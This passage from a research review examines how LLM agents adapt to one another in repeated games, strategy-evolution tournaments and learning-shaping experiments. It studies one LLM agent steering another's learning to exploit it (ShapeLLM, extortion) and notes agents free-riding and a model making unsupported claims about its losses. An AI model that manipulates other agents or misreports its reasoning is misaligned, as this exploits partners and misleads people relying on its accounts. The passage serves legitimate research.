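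The experiment suggests that a seller that keeps every past negotiation in context may, after a few failed deals, expect another failure even if the buyer is ready to compromise. A summary could remove some of the repetition, but only if the agent writing it does not turn a few bad weeks into a rule that the buyer can't be trusted.

### Sixteen agents choosing a letter

In the game used in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), two agents each choose one of ten letters. Both earn 100 if their letters match and lose 50 if they don't, so neither can gain by defecting. No letter is better than another, so the difficulty is agreeing on one.

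Each run had 16 agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash. Every agent had three neighbours, and in each of 1,600 rounds the software picked a random pair of neighbours to play. Each agent therefore had about 200 meetings, of which it remembered the last 2, 5 or 10. A memory entry contained the agent's choice, its partner's choice and whether they had matched. The study included 432 runs, 18 for each combination of memory length and network.

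The eight networks differed in how neighbours were connected. In the four that Mehdizadeh and Hilbert call decentralised, a convention could reach the whole population through a few links. The four centralised ones had longer paths and more local clusters. The researchers measured how quickly a run settled by finding the point after which the number of letters in use never rose more than half a letter above its final average.

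| Network and memory | Rounds until settled | Successful matches at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised, 2 meetings | 419 | 99.6% |
| Decentralised, 10 meetings | 615 | 85.2% |
| Centralised, 2 meetings | 926 | 94.2% |
| Centralised, 10 meetings | 190 | 89.1% |

Longer memory slowed settling in decentralised networks and made it much faster in centralised ones. In both, it reduced agreement by leaving more letters in use, and the centralised networks always kept more letters than the decentralised ones. When agents remembered ten meetings, the clusters quickly settled on different letters and stuck to them.

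Agents that connected otherwise separate parts of a network did worse than their neighbours. Suppose one of these agents has two neighbours who always use F and one who always uses Q. Its record then consists mostly of F, so it chooses F and fails in a third of its meetings. On average it earns

2/3 × 100 − 1/3 × 50 = 50

If the agent knew which neighbour it was about to meet, it could choose F with two of them and Q with the third, and earn 100 every time. But neither the memory entries nor the prompt identified the partner, so the agents adapted to the mix of partners they had met recently, much like a seller trained on pooled data from many buyers.

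The result is still good evidence of mutual adaptation. In 2,000 trials without memory, the model chose the ten letters about equally often, so no letter had an advantage at the start. In the typical run, no more than three letters were still in use after about 200 rounds. The agents could reach this agreement only by responding to each other's choices. But mutual adaptation is easiest in this kind of task, because both agents gain whenever one adapts to the other.

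Two other models also received 240 of the remembered histories. GPT-4o-mini chose the same letter as Gemini in 94.2% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 95.4%. The models therefore react to the same prompt in similar ways, but populations of them might not settle equally fast, since small differences can accumulate over 1,600 rounds.

### Beliefs about the partner or past rewards?

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then asked what rule the agents seemed to follow. One candidate was fictitious play, the rule of best responding to the frequencies of the other side's past moves, here limited to the moves in memory. If a share b of remembered partners chose a letter, choosing it should earn on average

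100b − 50(1 − b) = 150b − 50

The other candidate was a simple form of reinforcement learning that scores each letter by the average reward the agent itself has earned from it. Untried letters score zero.

Suppose an agent has chosen P five times. Its first partner also chose P, and the next four chose Y. Fictitious play scores Y at 150 × 0.8 − 50 = 70 and P at −20, so the agent should switch to Y. The reward-based rule also scores P at −20, because the agent earned 100 once and lost 50 four times. But it scores Y at zero, the same as the eight other letters the agent has never tried, so the rule predicts that the agent will give up P but not which letter it will choose instead.

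The researchers converted these scores into probabilities and checked how much each rule gave to the letters the agents chose. Fictitious play predicted the choices better at all three memory lengths, with the largest advantage when memory covered two meetings. Once the agents had mostly agreed, the rules predicted much the same choices, because the letter that partners used most had also earned the most.

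The prompt may explain part of this advantage. It told agents to analyse their history and decide which letter was most likely to succeed in the next round, which nearly describes fictitious play. Agents told only to earn points might behave differently. The comparison also covered only two simple rules, both of which ignore the order of past moves.

If agents do follow something like fictitious play, whether they settle depends on the game. In the letter game they settle, because copying the other side's usual choice brings the two together. In rock-paper-scissors, the same rule with a limited memory leads to a cycle. Suppose two players have so far seen each other play only rock. Both switch to paper. As papers replace rocks in their memories, scissors becomes the better reply, then rock, and so on:

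| Rounds remembered | Length of each run of one move | Rounds in a full cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 12 |
| 10 | 7 | 21 |

A longer memory slows the cycle but doesn't end it. Robinson's convergence proof applies only to players who remember every past move. With a window of ten moves, a new move always makes up a tenth of what the player sees.

The two players in this example always make the same move as each other, so every round is a tie and the cycle doesn't show in their rewards. A third player who knew the rule could use its own last ten moves to predict such an opponent's next move and win every round.

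These cycles follow from the rule, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not observe them. Some randomness in a model's choices would make the pattern less regular, and an LLM might detect the runs and stop following the rule. Cycling would still have been possible if reward-based learning had fit better, since players who learn only from rewards can also cycle. To find out what LLM agents do in rock-paper-scissors, researchers need to have them play it, ideally against opponents with a known pattern as well as against each other.

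### Notes about particular partners

Unlike the two experiments above, *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) let agents choose what to remember by writing their own notes. It also tested newer models, including GPT-6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Five agents, labelled A to E, moved around a grid world for up to 400 steps. They then played four more trials on the same map with the same hidden rules. After each trial, every agent rewrote its notes into a short list to take into the next one.

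The agents couldn't talk or see each other's scores, but each could watch the others within its field of view. The software also kept an accurate log of the rules each agent had discovered and what it had seen the others do. Guo and colleagues tested eight models, each in a team of five copies, and ran three such series per model in each of two games.

In OpenCleanup, agents earn a point for every apple they eat, but apples grow only when a shared river is clean enough. Cleaning earns nothing directly, and an agent first has to learn which combinations of tools remove which kinds of waste. Most models did better in the second trial than in the first, but the returns of several declined after that.

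To measure how widely a team shared the work, Guo and colleagues used an effective number of cleaners:

1 / Σ sᵢ²

where sᵢ is agent i's share of all the cleaning. If five agents do a fifth each, the result is 5. If one does 60% and the others 10% each, it is 1/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 2.5. This number fell over the five trials for nearly every model.

The number could fall because the agents had learned to specialise or because some were free-riding. Total cleaning helps distinguish the two. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and of Gemma 4 31B kept both their cleaning and their returns high while the work became more concentrated. Teams of four other models, including GPT-6-Sol, cleaned less and earned less in later trials, which looks more like free-riding.

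One GPT-6-Sol agent's notes show how such a change can start. The agent cleared no waste in the first two trials and ate 10 apples in the first and 15 in the second. In its notes, it correctly listed which kind of waste C, D and E had each worked on, then advised itself: "Let them clean while I harvest." By step 120 of the third trial, it still hadn't cleared any waste.

This is clearer evidence of adaptation to partners than anything in the letter game, because the agent identified the others, recorded what each did and planned around it. The lesson was a reasonable best response as long as the others kept cleaning. If several agents learn it at the same time, the river gets dirty and they all lose.

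In OpenHarvest, the agents share an orchard. An eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, so eating every apple in a patch ends its production for the rest of the trial. All eight models eventually stripped the orchard in every trial. Seven did so early and did not improve with experience.

A team of five Claude Opus 5.5 agents was the exception. They worked out that it was worth waiting for apples to regrow, and kept the orchard alive longest in the second trial. From the third trial onwards, the agents concluded in almost all of their notes that restraint wasn't worthwhile because the others took the apples anyway, and the orchard died sooner again.

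The decline resembles the memory curse, though these agents kept short notes instead of long transcripts. Each Claude agent may have learned that its partners were greedy, then taught them the same lesson by acting greedily itself. But the agents were also still learning how much each kind of apple was worth, which could have made them eat faster whatever the others did. A rerun in which four of the agents kept their second-trial notes would separate the two explanations.

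### The same model among different partners

Guo and colleagues also tested a team of five agents, each using a different model. Claude Opus 5.5 behaved quite differently in the two games. In OpenCleanup, it did a growing share of the cleaning over the five trials, while the agents using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team collected more apples than any team made up of copies of one model, except the all-Claude team. Claude earned far less than it had in the all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

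In the orchard, Claude still waited for apples to reach their most valuable stage, but it no longer left any to regrow. Its return fell to the level of the other models, and the orchard died as early as it did in those models' own teams.

The researchers describe Claude as a cooperator that works for the others' benefit in one game and gives up in the other. Self-interest could also explain both results, since Claude may have been looking for its own best response to its partners each time. If nobody else cleans the river, an agent that wants apples has to clean it, even if others eat most of them. In the other game, an agent gains almost nothing by leaving apples on the trees when its four partners are greedy.

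In the orchard, Claude probably did most of the adapting. The other four models had stripped their own orchards early in every trial, so they show little sign of having changed in response to Claude. There is better evidence of mutual adaptation in OpenCleanup, where Claude cleaned more as the others cleaned less, and each change gave the other side a reason to continue. With only three series, chance may account for part of the pattern. Repeating the series with the DeepSeek and Qwen agents reading their first-trial notes before every trial would test whether their later learning affected Claude. If Claude's share of the cleaning grew just as much, Claude would have been learning about the river or its partners' original habits instead.

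## Do LLM agents that rewrite their strategies against each other cycle or escalate?

In the experiments described so far, agents read about earlier meetings and then chose their next move. An LLM can also rewrite its strategy between matches. The strategy may be a program, a file of skills or a prompt, and it stays in use for every match until the next revision. The model's weights stay fixed, but a single revision can replace the whole strategy.

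When opponents revise their strategies too, a win over the latest opponent could be part of a cycle or an escalation. Researchers can tell the two apart by keeping every version and having old and new ones play each other. In an escalation, version 3 beats versions 1 and 2. In a cycle, version 3 beats version 2 and version 2 beats version 1, but version 1 beats version 3. Testing whether later versions do better against opponents they never trained against also helps.

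### Evolving programs in Core War

Kumar and colleagues ran both tests in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction, and the simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior can overwrite any cell, including its opponents' code. A process dies if it reaches an instruction called DAT, and the last warrior with a live process wins. Some warriors scatter DATs through memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for an enemy before attacking.

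The researchers' method, Digital Red Queen, starts with one warrior and adds a new champion in each round. Within a round, GPT-4.1 mini writes new warriors and modifies existing ones. The software sorts them by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best warrior of each type, so weak but unusual programs remain available as starting points. When the researchers kept only the best program, each round produced clearly worse warriors.

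A battle between N warriors is worth N points, spread evenly over its length, and the warriors still alive at each moment share that moment's points. If one of two warriors dies halfway through, the survivor gets 0.5 points for the first half and 1 for the second. The researchers chose each new champion by its score in battles that included the last K champions, with K ranging from 1 to 10.

The first experiment used fixed targets, with a separate 1,000-step search against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 283 of the 294 warriors, at least one of the resulting programs won or tied. But each program beat or tied only 27.9% of the warriors on average, so training against one opponent had produced specialists.

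The main experiment had 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. The researchers measured a champion's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors it could beat or tie without having trained against them. Average generality rose over the rounds at every value of K. One of the best programs beat 80.1% of the human-written warriors and tied another 4.4%. This is escalation in a useful sense, because later champions did better against unfamiliar warriors as well as against the earlier champions in their own run.

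Champions from different runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues measured each champion's behaviour by its scores against the human-written warriors, and these scores varied less between runs as the rounds went on. The code stayed as varied as before, so different programs were producing similar behaviour. The trend was weak and showed up only in averages over many runs, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

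### What the drop in cycles means

To measure cycling, Kumar and colleagues counted groups of three champions that beat each other in a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. The total across all runs was 77% lower with K = 10 than with K = 1. They don't give the totals, so it isn't clear how common the loops were.

A simple model helps to interpret the percentage. Suppose an older champion beats a newer one with probability u, independently for each pair. Three champions can form a loop in two ways, one with a single such upset and one with two, so the probability of a loop is

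u(1 − u)² + u²(1 − u) = u(1 − u)

If the upset rate u were 0.5 at K = 1, a quarter of all triplets would be loops. A 77% drop would leave just under 6% of triplets as loops, which corresponds to an upset rate of about 6%.

The training reduces u directly, because a new champion has to do well against its predecessors and a loop requires an older champion to beat a newer one. The drop in u therefore shows that the archive worked as intended, but it is weak evidence about whether LLM-written strategies would cycle without that pressure. The runs with K = 1 are better evidence, and they contained many loops. Even there, a loop means only that an old champion would beat the newest one if it came back, and the LLM may never have returned to the old strategy.

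Old champions in Digital Red Queen also never change, so each new warrior adapts to a fixed set of opponents that cannot respond. Kumar and colleagues leave to future work a version in which many agents revise at the same time.

### Overfitting to opponents in capture the flag

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used a similar archive in a more complicated game. Two teams of three agents play capture the flag on a simulated stretch of water 160 metres long. Each team's strategy is a Python program of 500 to 1,700 lines, and an LLM rewrites all of it after seeing how it performed against each opponent.

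The FAMOU system adds each new champion to the pool of opponents and doubles the weight of the opponent that the champion does worst against. With five equally weighted opponents, that one's share would rise from 20% to 40%, and the others would fall to 15% each. FAMOU also tests the leading candidates in 20 games per opponent, rather than the three that ordinary candidates play. In a preliminary check, the ranking from three games had a correlation of only 0.11 with the ranking from longer tests.

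The researchers compared FAMOU with two systems that evolve programs against fixed opponents. These are the win rates using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs:

| System | Opponents used in training | Opponents never seen |
|---|---|---|
| FAMOU | 74.3% | 61.7% |
| ShinkaEvolve | 78.0% | 34.2% |
| OpenEvolve | 68.8% | 31.2% |

ShinkaEvolve did best against familiar opponents but lost most games against new ones. All three systems had 400 rounds of revision, although FAMOU used more computing power because its tests were longer.

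It is harder to say which of FAMOU's features made the difference. Li and colleagues removed them one at a time in single runs with Gemini-2.5-Flash, scoring each version on a combination of win rate and winning margin. The full system scored 0.521, and leaving champions out of the opponent pool lowered the score to 0.450. That drop could be chance, because three runs of the full system had a standard deviation of 0.108. Removing the longer tests lowered the score most, to 0.385, which was worse than removing all three features (0.432). Accurate measurement may have mattered at least as much as opponents that improve.

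FAMOU's programs also acquired new tactics. One simulates the next 1.5 seconds for each of 23 possible headings before choosing, which none of the starting programs did. A FAMOU program later came first in the hardware round-robin and third in the simulated event of a competition at the AAMAS 2026 conference.

Li and colleagues did not measure cycling. They plotted the best program's score, which rose in sudden jumps between long plateaus, but such a curve would not show whether programs returned to earlier tactics. The game does seem partly cyclic, since OpenEvolve's programs beat ShinkaEvolve's in direct matches despite scoring lower against the standard opponents.

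### Lessons from games against an unchanging copy

Text can evolve in the same way as code. *MEMO* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with eight candidate contexts for a model. Each contained a prompt and could also include lessons from a shared memory bank. In each of five generations, every candidate played 50 games, for a total of 2,000.

After each generation, the model reviewed some of the finished games and wrote down lessons. It added each new lesson to the bank, merging it with any similar one. If a new lesson contradicted an old one, the model deleted both. Three quarters of the next candidates received a sample of lessons from the bank. The software ranked candidates by estimated skill minus the uncertainty in the estimate, so a candidate that won three out of three games by luck would not automatically survive.

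Xie and colleagues call this self-play, but each candidate played against the same model with a default prompt that never changed. The final tests used three other fixed models as opponents. The two sides therefore could not cycle, and the researchers did not look for loops among the candidates.

The deletion rule suits a fixed opponent better than a changing one. A seller's notes might contain both "this buyer pays 58" and "this buyer leaves at 58". If the buyer has learned to walk away, both notes were true when the seller wrote them, and deleting them would remove the contradiction, which is the best evidence that the buyer has changed.

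Against the three fixed models, MEMO worked well. It raised GPT-4o-mini's average win rate over five games from 25.1% to 49.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers also tested UnstableBaselines, an RL method that trains the weights through self-play over 38,000 games:

| Game | Type | Default prompt | MEMO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNegotiation | Negotiation | 24.0% | 48.0% | 41.1% |
| TwoDollar | Negotiation | 17.1% | 48.4% | 30.4% |
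| Kuhn poker | Hidden information | 45.3% | 60.0% | 52.7% |
| Briscola | Hidden information | 2.8% | 31.1% | 53.3% |
| SimpleTak | Perfect information | 15.1% | 34.0% | 47.3% |
| Average | | 20.9% | 44.3% | 45.0% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that MEMO gains most in negotiation and hidden-information games, while RL remains better in perfect-information games, where players can see everything. The negotiation results support this, but the evidence for the rest is weaker. RL also won clearly in Briscola, a card game with hidden hands. The only perfect-information game was SimpleTak, where a second RL method, SPIRAL, scored 32.7%, slightly below MEMO.

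The stored lessons account for much of the gain. In three of the games, GPT-4o-mini's average win rate started at 23.8%. Selecting better prompts without a memory bank raised it to 27.1%, memory alone raised it to 34.2%, and the two together raised it to 48.1%. One lesson, which is not in the rules of SimpleNegotiation, was that opponents may value the same resources differently, so it helps to find out what they want before making an offer.

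### Revising while the others revise

When several agents revise their strategies at once, an edit that worked against the opponents it was tested on can fail because those opponents have changed too. Suppose four firms sell the same product, and each earns 100 minus the four firms' total output on every unit it makes. A firm's best output is then half the difference between 100 and the other three firms' combined output. In equilibrium, each firm makes 20 units.

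If all four firms currently make 22, each firm's best response is (100 − 66)/2 = 17. But all four switch to 17 together, so each firm's next best response is 24.5. The one after that is 13.25, and the swings keep growing. If each firm instead responds to the average of the most recent rounds, up to eight, each firm's output goes from 22 to 17, 20.75 and 20.125, and then stays within 0.4 of the equilibrium.

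*Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents OASE, a method that tests revisions when agents rewrite their strategies against each other. Each of four agents has a file of up to five written skills. In every generation, an LLM proposes four edited versions of each file, and the software compares each version with the current file in 64 pairs of simulated games. Both games in a pair use the same random events and the same stored opponents, taken from the last eight generations.

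An edited version can replace the current file only if it earns at least 0.005 more on average. If no version qualifies, the agent keeps its old file. When several qualify, the choice also favours skills that differ from the other agents'. All accepted edits take effect together, and the software stores the new files as opponents for later tests.

Pairing the games removes luck that affects both versions equally. In one of the two test environments, it halved the variance of the estimated gain. That still leaves a standard error of about 0.024, nearly five times the acceptance threshold, so some acceptances could have been due to luck. Zhang and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that accounts for this uncertainty, but it wasn't the default in their experiments.

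The first environment was a sealed-bid auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Each bidder's value for the item is random between 0 and 1, and in equilibrium everyone bids 75% of their value. The second was a market like the one above, known as Cournot competition, where each firm also has a private cost. The comparison was with agents that revised their skills from raw records of play, in the style of Reflexion. Both methods used Qwen3.5-397B-A17B for 15 generations, and these are averages over 20 runs:

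| Environment | Final distance from equilibrium, OASE | Reflexion-style | Accepted revisions per generation, OASE | Reflexion-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 0.057 | 0.133 | 0.78 | 3.98 |
| Cournot | 0.065 | 0.077 | 0.73 | 4.00 |

With four agents, four revisions is the maximum, so the Reflexion-style agents changed their skills almost every time. In the auction, OASE mostly stayed near the equilibrium while the other method drifted away from it. A limited search for better bidding rules gained less against the final OASE agents (0.010) than against the others (0.049), which suggests the OASE agents were harder to exploit.

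The auction result probably has little to do with opponents that change. If the other three bidders all bid some fixed share k of their values, a bid of b wins with probability (b/k)³. The expected profit for a bidder with value v is

(v − b)(b/k)³

This is highest at b = 0.75v for any k of at least 0.75. The other bidders' revisions change how often a bidder wins, but not its best bid. OASE's advantage in the auction may therefore come mainly from rejecting bad edits. Its advantage was much smaller in Cournot competition, where the best response depends on what the opponents do.

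The experiment can't separate these causes, because the Reflexion-style agents had no stored opponents, no paired games and no acceptance threshold. Zhang and colleagues say they would need to remove the parts one at a time. They designed the archive to stabilise learning but did not measure cycling. Distance from equilibrium would be a poor measure of cycling, since players in matching pennies can circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

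### Tournaments between separate codebases

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) runs tournaments in which neither side controls the other's strategy. Each model keeps its own codebase for 15 rounds. In every round it has up to 30 steps to edit its code, and then the programs compete. Both sides get the logs, but neither has access to the other's code. A model's only memory is what it has written into its own codebase.

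Yang and colleagues had eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, play 1,680 tournaments in six games, including poker and Core War. Both sides keep revising their strategies in response to what happened, so the strategies could cycle. The researchers don't report a count of cycles, but some of their results are relevant to the question.

If two models kept finding counters to each other's latest program, the winner would change often. In Core War, the winner differed from the previous round's winner only 18.2% of the time with two players and 48.4% with six. If every player were equally likely to win each round, these figures would be 50% and 83%, so leads lasted longer than chance would produce. That makes rapid alternation unlikely, but it doesn't rule out slower cycles or cycles among programs that never take the lead.

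Models that fell behind rarely recovered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of the rounds that followed a loss. After five losses in a row, its chance of winning the next round was below 15%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to an inability to reconsider a failing strategy.

Part of the drop would occur even if nobody's skill changed, because a loss is more likely against a strong opponent. Suppose a model wins every round in 56% of its tournaments and a third of the rounds in the others. It then wins about 71% of all rounds but only a third of the rounds that follow a loss. The opponent may also be improving, which can obscure a model's own progress, as in hide-and-seek.

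The models' editing habits are stronger evidence of poor adaptation. The researchers had GPT-5 judge whether past logs or tests supported each round's edits, and checked a sample of its judgements by hand. For every model except the two Claude models, the edits lacked such support in more than 65% of rounds. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes in more than half of its rounds. In 46% of its rounds of the game BattleSnake, it made unsupported claims about why it had lost.

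Showing the models their opponents' code did not reliably help. In an extra set of Core War tournaments, three models could read the program their opponent had used in the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read it in 99.3% of rounds, and its share of wins fell by 1.8 percentage points. GPT-5 read it in 12.8% of rounds, and its share rose by 7.8 points. A model that can't turn its opponent's code into a counter-strategy is unlikely to drive a fast arms race, but these models date from 2025, and newer ones may be much better at this.

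When a model faced the same opponent in several BattleSnake tournaments, the programs it wrote in different tournaments became less alike over the rounds. This is compatible with the convergence that Kumar and colleagues found, which was in behaviour rather than code.

In *CATArena*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) made every agent's code public after each round, so agents could copy a stronger competitor instead of countering it. Over four rounds of Texas Hold'em and bridge, the average score rose and the gap between agents narrowed, which the researchers attribute to weaker agents imitating successful strategies. In a separate comparison, though, most models did no better with their competitors' code than with only their own logs.

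Fu and colleagues call the pattern in chess "oscillation", but it differs from strategy cycling. They scored each program against the programs from all rounds. In a pure cycle, each new program would beat the previous one, but the average score against all the programs would stay flat. In chess, the average score fell, so the agents were replacing good programs with worse ones. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of chess and the agents' poor judgement of their own work.

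In a longer run of seven rounds, the rankings changed often at first and then settled, and later revisions brought smaller gains. This looks more like escalation levelling off than a cycle. But each of the main experiments was a single chain of revisions, so another run might develop differently. The researchers could have used their results to count rock-paper-scissors loops between programs, but they report no such count.

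### Would agents with separate owners behave the same way?

The systems that limit cycling need access to opponents that someone who owns only one of the agents would not normally have. Kumar and colleagues and Li and colleagues could run any past champion as often as they liked. OASE needs a copy of each opponent's skills. Comparing four edits with the current file takes at least 320 simulated games per agent in each generation, whereas the agents played only 20 real ones. The company behind the seller in the weekly negotiation has only its transcripts, which don't show how the buyer would have responded to a different offer. The company could test edits against an LLM that imitates the buyer, but the results would be only as reliable as the imitation.

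These designers also want a champion that beats every earlier version, while a seller earns money only from its current buyers. Preparing for a tactic that buyers have all abandoned brings no immediate profit, so an owner that adjusts to the latest results is closer to the K = 1 condition in Core War, where loops were more common. A seller with many buyers might still get some of the benefit of an archive unintentionally, because buyers that rarely update would keep using old tactics.

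CodeClash comes closest to a setting where agents have different owners, because its models come from different developers, keep their code private and learn about each other only from logs. But both sides revise their code exactly once per round, and each round can supply logs from hundreds or thousands of games. Real owners would make revisions at different times and with much less evidence. The contests also have a winner and a loser, whereas a buyer and a seller both lose if they fail to reach a deal.

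To learn much more about co-adaptation from these tournaments, researchers could apply the freezing test described earlier, keeping one model's codebase fixed after the first round. They could also save every version and play all 15 of one model's programs against all 15 of the other's. From these 225 pairings per tournament, they could see whether old programs beat newer opponents, and so whether the two sides had escalated or cycled.

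## Can one agent exploit the way another learns?

In the tournaments above, each agent revised its strategy to beat what its opponent had just done. An agent can also consider what its opponent will learn from a meeting, and accept a worse result now to face a more favourable opponent later. Extortion and LOLA do this in the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers have tested whether one LLM agent can steer another's learning, and have used smaller networks to study what happens when both sides try.

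### What changes when the opponent learns

Suppose the seller asks for 58 every week and the buyer could pay up to 63. If the seller's policy never changes, refusing earns the buyer nothing this week and doesn't change next week's price. The buyer should therefore pay, earning 5 a week, or 260 over a year.

Now suppose the seller keeps notes, and after four failed negotiations in a row it concludes that this buyer never pays more than 50. A buyer that refuses for four weeks earns 13 in each of the remaining 48 weeks, a total of 624. The buyer only has to guess correctly what the seller will infer from four failures, and it can do that without reading the seller's notes.

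This tactic doesn't work on a seller that never changes its price, and a buyer that knows this has no reason to try it. But a seller that never changes also gives opponents unlimited time to search for its other mistakes, as KataGo's attackers did.

How easily a learner can be exploited also depends on how many partners it trains with. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* that when a learner updates on a batch of B games, the effect of one move in one game on the update is only about 1/B. However, the updated policy applies to all B games, so an agent that plays in all of them can still profit from steering it.

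Suppose a seller is trained on negotiations with 10,000 buyers, and its price would fall from 58 to 50 if all of them refused once. A buyer that refuses alone loses 5 and lowers the price by only about 0.0008, so refusing isn't worth it. A company that runs all 10,000 buyers would lose 5 once on each buyer, then save 8 in every later negotiation.

### A slow learner against a fast one

Garcia Segura and colleagues trained two LLM agents against each other, both using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. One agent, a naive learner, played 20-round games five at a time and updated its weights after each set to earn more reward per game. Before each move, it received the rules and the result of the last round.

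The other agent, the shaper, used a method called ShapeLLM. It also saw a running tally of results that carried over from one game to the next, such as "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3" in the prisoner's dilemma. The shaper updated its weights only after five games in a row, to maximise reward over all 100 rounds. The naive learner had changed several times during those rounds.

This longer horizon makes steering possible. If a move lowers the shaper's reward in the first game but makes the learner cooperate more in the third, the shaper's update can still reinforce that move. The tally shows how the learner's behaviour is changing, even though the shaper does not observe the learner's weights.

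These are the average rewards per round after training. The last column gives the average reward that the payoffs allow a player to guarantee itself, whatever the other player does.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |
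| Stag hunt | 1.30 and 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper earned close to the maximum reward of 4. It earns at most 1 in any round where the learner defects, so the learner must have cooperated about 99% of the time. The extortion strategy described earlier earns at most 3.4 and leaves the other player with 1.8. Here, the learner earned far less than the 1 it could have got by always defecting.

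Both agents cooperated often at first. The shaper then sharply reduced its own cooperation and held it at that lower level for a while, which kept the learner cooperating, before slowly withdrawing the rest.

The learner may have failed to escape because it had stopped producing the evidence it needed. Each of its updates used about 100 rounds. If it cooperated in 99% of rounds, more than a third of its updates would contain no defection, so it would rarely see that defecting had a higher payoff. The seller that accepts 50 every week has the same problem.

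In matching pennies, the shaper won about equally often with two heads and with two tails, so the learner had become predictable in some way other than simply showing one side. One of the learners started near even odds, showing heads with a probability between 0.32 and 0.66, depending on the previous round. If those probabilities hadn't changed, the shaper could have earned at most 0.36 a round, but it earned 0.99.

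However, the researchers gave the naive learners in this game a tenth of their usual learning rate, because at the usual rate two naive learners settled on fixed moves instead of mixing. The slower learning may have made the naive learners easier to shape.

In Chicken, the learner loses out in a different way. Both players earn 2 if they swerve. If only one swerves, it earns 1 and the other earns 3, and if neither does, both lose 5. Two naive learners always ended up with one swerving and the other going straight, but which one went straight varied between runs. The shaper began going straight early in training, and the learner adapted by swerving. Swerving was the learner's best response, but it led to the equilibrium the shaper preferred.

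The shaper helped its partner in the stag hunt. In this game, two players who both hunt a stag earn 4 each, but a player who hunts it alone earns nothing. A player who hunts a hare earns 3 if the other hunts the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hares, while every pair that included a shaper learned to hunt the stag.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation earned the shaper 6 instead of 3, while the learner's payoffs stayed the same. The shaper then guided the pair to cooperation, and the learner earned 2.86. The researchers considered rewarding the shaper for the two players' combined payoff instead. But the equilibrium would then be for the shaper to cooperate while the learner defects, because a player that values any cooperation has no reason to cooperate only when the other player does.

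### Ruling out simpler explanations

The shaper might have succeeded simply because it had more information than the learner. To check, the researchers gave one of two naive learners a tally that restarted with each game. The tally made no difference to the results in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. In chicken, the player with the tally averaged 2.60 and its opponent 1.38, but this advantage came from a favourable starting point. When the researchers relabelled the opponent's moves, which changed how it played at the start, the player with the tally always ended up with 1 and the opponent with 3.

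This shows that a tally within each game isn't enough. The control removed both the shaper's memory between games and the longer period over which it maximised its reward, so we can't tell which of these two advantages mattered.

The shaper also succeeded against learners that started out more or less cooperative, earning between 3.95 and 3.99 in the prisoner's dilemma. Its results depended somewhat more on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt gave the rules as a table, the shaper earned 3.50 and the learner 0.53. When the prompt listed the two moves in reverse order, both agents initially cooperated almost every time (or showed heads or swerved, in the other games). In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, the shaper then learned reliably only after the researchers added a reward for exploration.

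Garcia Segura and colleagues also adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents, which an agent couldn't easily do against a real trading partner. Their experiments were simple, with one small model, single-token moves, and games with two players and two moves each. They note that agents able to talk might signal their intentions or negotiate before moving, which could make shaping easier or harder.

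### How mutual extortion can become cooperation

A naive learner does not try to steer the shaper. Weis and colleagues studied the case where each player can exploit the other's adaptation, using small recurrent networks that process the game one round at a time. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 and the other player loses 1.

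The networks learned to cooperate when half their games were against random fixed strategies. To find out why, the researchers repeated the process in separate steps.

First they trained a network only against the fixed strategies. Each strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible result of the previous round. The network learned to work out what kind of opponent it faced and switch to a best response within a single 100-round game. Its weights didn't change during the game, so this adaptation came entirely from the input it had received so far.

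Next, the researchers froze this network and trained a new one against it. The new network learned to extort the frozen one, getting it to cooperate on unfair terms. With the standard training method, the extorter earned about 1.25 a round, more than it would get from mutual cooperation. With the researchers' own method, it earned about 0.9.

Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Each pressured the other into cooperating more within a game, and weight updates then reinforced the change.

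Extorters can push each other towards cooperation because extortion still rewards a partner for cooperating. With the payoffs used earlier, a player gains by cooperating if doing so raises the other player's chance of cooperating in the next round by more than 33 percentage points. The extortion strategy described earlier raises it by 60. Two such extorters start out in mutual defection, but each gains by cooperating more, so both learn to do so. If they became so forgiving that the increase dropped below 33 points, each would gain by cooperating less.

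With the standard training method, pairs of extorter networks moved towards cooperation but fell back into defection with some random seeds. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

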